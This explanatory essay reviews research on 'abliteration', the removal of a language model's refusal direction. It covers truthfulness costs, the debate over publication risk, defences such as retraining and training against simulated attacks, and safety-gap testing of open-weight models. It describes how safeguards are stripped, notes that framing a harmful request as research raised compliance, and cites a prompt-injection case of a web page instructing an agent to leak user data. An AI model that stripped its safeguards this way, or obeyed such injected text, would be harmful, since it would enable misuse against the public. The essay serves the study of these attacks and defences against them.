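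The blogger concluded that most of the loss on TruthfulQA is intrinsic to removing refusal, perhaps because the benchmark's questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, where a truthful answer draws on some of the same caution. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the careful edit still used a direction found by subtracting averages, and Wollschläger and colleagues had reduced the loss by optimizing the direction instead. In the one model tested, better selection among the averaged directions did not help much, but a better kind of direction still might.

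Multiple-choice questions may also understate the problem. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* (2026) reports a drop of a few points on multiple-choice questions, but a twelve-point rise in asserted falsehoods when the model writes freely. The edited model's internal knowledge of what is true appeared intact, but the edit had changed what it would assert, and the KL check did not detect the change. This is hard to reconcile with FailSpy's promise that only refusal behaviour would change.

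### The argument over usefulness

Nanda had described the project as a test of whether understanding a model's internals could do anything useful on a real task. He tentatively thought it had succeeded, "though less than I would have liked". A commenter on the April post disagreed. The commenter accepted that removing refusals was a real task, but argued that the method did not improve on existing ways of doing it and so gave no reason to trust interpretability techniques more than before.

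This reflects a common worry that interpretability researchers fool themselves. A large model contains so many patterns that someone looking for anything interpretable will find something, and may then tell a persuasive but mistaken story about it. Another researcher in the thread argued that one way to guard against this is to do something difficult on a real system that existing techniques cannot do. The refusal work does not meet that standard, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

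Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the work on narrower grounds. He agreed that it did not yet beat well-tuned alternatives, but said the group had picked its target from the fairly small set of behaviours that matter in practice and had done something interesting with it. He thought this should at least rule out an extreme "streetlight effect", in which researchers get results only because they look where results are easy to find. The sceptic accepted that this made the findings slightly better.

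Nanda asked whether a good result on HarmBench would count as success. The sceptic said it would if the method beat the best existing techniques under the same assumptions. The full paper reported the mixed HarmBench results described earlier, but most of the rival attacks there work through the prompt, so the comparison doesn't resolve the sceptic's doubt about careful fine-tuning.

One participant then pointed to the method's popularity, saying that if better methods already existed, the edited Llama 3 models would have drawn little interest. Nanda cited enthusiasm on Twitter and Lermen's decision to use the method. A comment in the thread also cited the thousands of abliterated models, which came later.

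Popularity is weak evidence of technical quality. The crude Qwen edit had more than 200,000 downloads, although the careful version refused less and scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA. Heretic came to dominate production despite having the largest average losses in Young's small comparison. 10a Labs found that Dolphin, a family known mainly for fine-tuning, was the most common choice among applications that use uncensored models, powering 30% of them. The company attributes this mostly to Dolphin being in the default catalogue of a popular program for running models. People seem to choose what is easy to get, and few can compare an abliterated model with a well-made fine-tune of the same original.

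A sceptic might also doubt that the finding was real, and the method's adoption is better evidence on that question. Hobbyists with no stake in the theory have applied the edit to many models that Arditi's group never studied, and it has often worked. That would be unlikely if the refusal direction were an artefact of the group's experiments. Nanda now calls the paper one of his favourite short examples of "how interpretability is real". He had not expected much from it, because he already considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions. By the time of his retrospective, the paper had more than 400 citations, and he often met people who wrongly believed it had introduced the idea of steering a model along a direction.

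## How the authors judged the risk of publishing

In the same retrospective, Nanda reconsidered whether the group should have published the method. The group had defended publication in both the April 2024 post and the June paper.

### Three statements on risk

In the April post, Arditi and colleagues asked whether publishing a new way to remove a model's refusals would do more good than harm. They acknowledged that their method was simpler and cheaper than earlier ones, but did not think disclosing it introduced new risk. Other researchers had already shown that anyone could cheaply undo safety fine-tuning by training a model further on harmful examples. The developers of all the tested models had also released base versions, which had no safety fine-tuning.

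The point about base models is weaker. A base model continues whatever text it receives and has little or no training in following instructions, so it is a poor substitute for a chat model that no longer refuses. Base models may also refuse requests. A September 2024 post on the same forum was titled *Base LLMs refuse too*.

In the June paper, Arditi and colleagues conceded slightly more, accepting that the method "marginally lowers the bar". They estimated that jailbreaking a 70-billion-parameter model took less than $5 of computing, but argued that the method did not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights. They also thought that the models of 2024 posed a relatively low risk of misuse, but that this could change as models improved.

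Fine-tuning was cheap by then. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reviews the earlier research in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article for CTC Sentinel (2026). In October 2023, one group removed a commercial model's safety behaviour with ten examples and a few dollars of paid fine-tuning. The same month, Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to roughly 1%. A drop from $200 to $5 would hardly matter to someone planning a serious crime, though it matters more to a hobbyist who wants to edit many models.

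The third statement is Nanda's retrospective. Some copies of the page omit the writer's name, but the writer mentions supervising the paper, and Nanda was its primary supervisor. The retrospective probably dates from the winter of 2025–26, because it is missing from a September 2025 copy of the page but appears in one from April 2026. That winter's *LessWrong Review*, an annual assessment by the forum's users in December and January, also covered posts from 2024.

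Nanda writes that he had considered publication "clearly fine", because anyone who "actually cared" about removing refusals would fine-tune a model. He concedes that he was "wrong on that one", since there was real demand for something easier. But he believes that jailbroken open models would have been available even without the paper, and he guesses that its influence on other researchers outweighs any effect it had on misuse.

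### How much difference publication made

The April argument's step from "people can already do this" to "publishing adds no risk" is invalid because how many people do something depends partly on how hard it is. The thousands of abliterated models suggest that many people who had not fine-tuned a model to stop refusing were willing to use an easier tool.

Nanda's other argument still holds despite this objection. He points out that with open models, "you only need one person who actually cares" for everyone else to benefit. That person edits and uploads the model, and other users only have to download it. A method that lets a thousand more people make the edit may therefore add little to what a would-be criminal can get. Dolphin, the uncensored family that 10a Labs found most often in applications, supports his case because it comes mainly from fine-tuning.

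The argument is strongest for popular models that someone would have uncensored anyway. Someone has to repeat the work for each new release, and a cheaper method makes people more likely to do it quickly and for obscure models too. CTC Sentinel reports that people have stripped safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release. Nobody knows how closely fine-tuners would have kept up without the new method. Publication probably led to uncensored versions of more models, and sooner, but changed little for anyone determined to find one.

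The method probably wouldn't have stayed unknown for long either, because its main parts were already public. If Zou was right in the dispute over credit, his team had already shown the essential result, and Arditi's group had even less to disclose. The group's claim to novelty conflicts only mildly with its claim to have added no risk, because a method can be new and still add little risk.

The one-supplier argument also implies that a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should judge the model as if it had no refusals, since one person can remove them for everyone. One participant in the April thread went further and argued that nobody should train a model that could materially help someone design a bioweapon. The participant said that a developer who discovered such an ability should destroy the model rather than release it with some mitigations and hope that nobody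 would find a clever jailbreak.

### Whether refusing is a form of alignment

All of this assumes that refusals are worth protecting, which one reader of the April post questioned. The reader was disappointed that researchers who worry about existential risk had accepted the language of "safety" and "harm". The reader argued that a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned, or is at most misaligned with "corporate censorship policies". But the reader saw some value in robust refusals, because being able to make a model follow a company's policy against the user's wishes is better than not being able to do even that.

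Nanda replied that the project was primarily interpretability work and that the group was not making a strong claim about the importance of refusals for safety. He agreed that much of what the reader called censorship was "dumb", and did not care whether GPT-4 used rude words. He thought refusals had little to do with deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, but that they mattered for preventing misuse. He expected that models would eventually be able to help terrorists make better bioweapons, although he did not think any could yet. Companies would want to offer those models through an API, which lets customers use a model without downloading it, and he wanted the models to be "as jailbreak proof as possible".

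Others in the thread pointed out that "do what the user asks" is not a complete rule. A model browsing the web may find a page containing instructions to send its user's private data to a stranger. Ignoring those instructions is close to a refusal, and it protects the user. Another participant argued that an AI with real responsibility has to refuse requests from people who lack the authority to make them, just as a president should not launch a nuclear strike because a passer-by asks.

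Nanda's answer is convincing for models behind an API, where users cannot reach the weights. It is a weaker argument for relying on refusals in open-weight models, because his own group had shown how easy they are to remove. Refusals in a downloaded model may still deter casual misuse, but they can't serve the purpose he describes if someone is willing to look for an edited copy.

FailSpy's stated aim of removing an undesirable tendency to refuse users is closer to the reader's view. But the reader objected to a choice of words and a research priority, while FailSpy acted on the preference by releasing models. Nanda shared some of FailSpy's impatience with needless refusals, but they disagreed about refusals that might prevent serious harm. FailSpy's edit weakens those refusals along with the needless ones.

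The reader and FailSpy could point to cases where refusals obstruct legitimate work. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* describes how the AI company Hugging Face tried to use a commercially hosted model to analyse logs from a cyberattack, but the model refused on safety grounds. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open model, which also let it keep the logs and credentials on its own computers. The example is a good argument for open models but a weaker one for abliteration, since GLM 5.2 apparently did the work without anyone editing it first.

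### Attempts at sturdier safety training

Arditi's group hoped that publishing the method would motivate developers to make safety fine-tuning more robust. Researchers, at least, responded, and Nanda names a Meta paper on guarding against the technique as one of his favourite follow-ups. He probably means the paper on ReFAT, a method that trains a model to keep refusing even when the refusal direction is removed.

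In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that ordinary refusals are easy to remove because they are short and formulaic, which concentrates the refusal signal in one place. They therefore fine-tuned three small models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain the ethical reasons. The training data contained 4,289 harmful requests with such answers and 5,711 ordinary requests, included to preserve the models' usefulness.

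They then abliterated the ordinary and retrained versions of each model and tested them on 550 harmful questions:

| Model | Ordinary version: refusals before edit (%) | Ordinary version: refusals after edit (%) | Retrained version: refusals before edit (%) | Retrained version: refusals after edit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
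| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

The edit also did more damage to two of the retrained models than to their ordinary versions. Llama-2 lost 4.6 points on MMLU instead of 0.7, and the smallest Qwen lost 5.2 instead of 1.3. This partly helps defenders, because an attacker ends up with a worse model that still refuses. Abu Shairah and colleagues take it as a sign that refusal has become more entangled with the model's other abilities. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen, however, kept refusing and lost only half a point.

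The defense held up well against the original attack, but Abu Shairah and colleagues removed only one direction at a time. They tried every candidate direction and kept the one that reduced refusals most without making the model incoherent. An attacker who removes more than one might do better, given the later evidence that several directions can control refusal.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, make a similar criticism of the whole field. They write that researchers had tested each earlier defence, including this one, against at most one abliteration-type attack. Newer attacks remove a whole set of directions, or match the full spread of harmful and harmless activations instead of just their averages. Brugere and colleagues also object that many earlier evaluations used a single harm score, which rewards a model for evasive answers or gibberish. This objection applies less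 to Abu Shairah and colleagues, who did measure coherence.

Another defence simulates the attack during training. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that abliteration often defeats defences that other researchers had designed against harmful fine-tuning. It succeeded 93% of the time on an undefended model, 80% on a model defended with SEAM and 76% on one defended with TAR. Their own method computes the abliterated version of the model at each training step, then adjusts the original so that the abliterated version would be less likely to produce harmful text. This reduced the attack's success rate to 49% on the otherwise undefended model, 64% with SEAM and 55% with TAR. They present the method as a first attempt, and abliteration is still useful to an attacker at these rates.

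Brugere and colleagues instead try to remove the difference that abliteration uses to find its direction. They measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the refusal direction, relative to how much each group varies:

d = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

Suppose harmful requests average 10 along the direction, harmless ones average 2, and each group has a variance of 4. Then d is 64/8 = 8, and an attacker can easily find the direction. If training moves the averages to 5 and 4, d falls to 1/8, and the two groups overlap almost completely. Subtracting one average from the other then reveals little about what controls refusal. The training also rewards the model for refusing and answering the same requests as before, so that removing the signal does not also remove its ability to refuse. The training recalculates the direction at every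 step, as an attacker would after each change to the model.

Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences against five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and this method had the best average score. They did not include the longer refusals of Abu Shairah and colleagues, so it remains unclear how well that defence works against newer attacks.

Brugere and colleagues also leave out harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. If fine-tuning was already so cheap that abliteration added little risk, as Arditi's group argued in 2024, then blocking abliteration alone removes little risk. It would still inconvenience hobbyists, but an open-weight model needs to withstand both methods before its refusals can stop a capable attacker.

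### Release decisions and the models of 2026

The group also hoped its finding would inform decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models. Five days after the April post, a Q&A about SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, linked to it. Nanda thinks the work probably made people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are, but doesn't know whether this led to any change.

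One practical result is a way to measure what releasing a model would make available. In 2025 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. The toolkit removes a model's safeguards, either by fine-tuning or by a version of directional ablation adapted from the work of Arditi's group, and compares the model's behaviour before and after. FAR.AI's researchers tested Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on hazardous biology. They multiplied each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by the share of dangerous open-ended requests it answered, and called the product its "effective dangerous capabilities".

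The gap between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions grew with the size of the model, which can happen even if larger models' safeguards are no weaker. Suppose a small model answers 50% of the questions correctly and a large one 75%, and that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10% to 90% in both. The small model's score rises by 0.40 and the large one's by 0.60, only because the large one knows more. The score is also a rough measure, since picking the right option on a test is easier than giving someone usable help. But it reflects how much a model could contribute once it stops refusing, which a developer needs to know before release.

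Developers do not seem to publish such tests. Hadley writes in CTC Sentinel that he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer tried to remove the model's safeguards and reported the results. He wants this testing to become standard before release. If a highly capable model's safeguards can be removed, he wants the developer to control its release or not release it at all. He also writes that AI safety researchers have largely ignored resistance to abliteration. That is too harsh, given the defences above, but the academic tests involve fairly small models, and none comes from a developer about to release a large one.

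The case for such testing is stronger now than in 2024, because the group's premise that misuse risk was low has become harder to defend. CTC Sentinel describes a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026, shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights. On average the model completed 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. The unedited model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Size may not prevent editing, since researchers have already removed refusals from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Few individuals own the hardware to run such a model, but a company could remove its refusals and offer it as an online service.

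Hadley's organisation also tested whether models give terrorists more than they could find online. Its pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models and compared them with what automated web searches found. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available. Two of the models had already had their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

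The pilot is small and does not isolate the effect of abliteration. Around a third of answers gave real assistance, and most of those came from models with their safeguards intact. Presenting a request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI was used as an operational assistant, but Hadley does not attribute any of them to an edited model. There is therefore much better evidence than in 2024 that capable models can help with serious crimes, but still none that abliteration in particular has caused such crimes.

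Anthropic, which builds closed models, supports open models where the risks are limited but proposes mandatory safety testing for sufficiently powerful ones, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The firm finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated actors from obtaining advanced capabilities. Arditi's group made a similar argument about such actors to justify publishing. Both arguments leave out the people who would use a capability only if it were easy to get.
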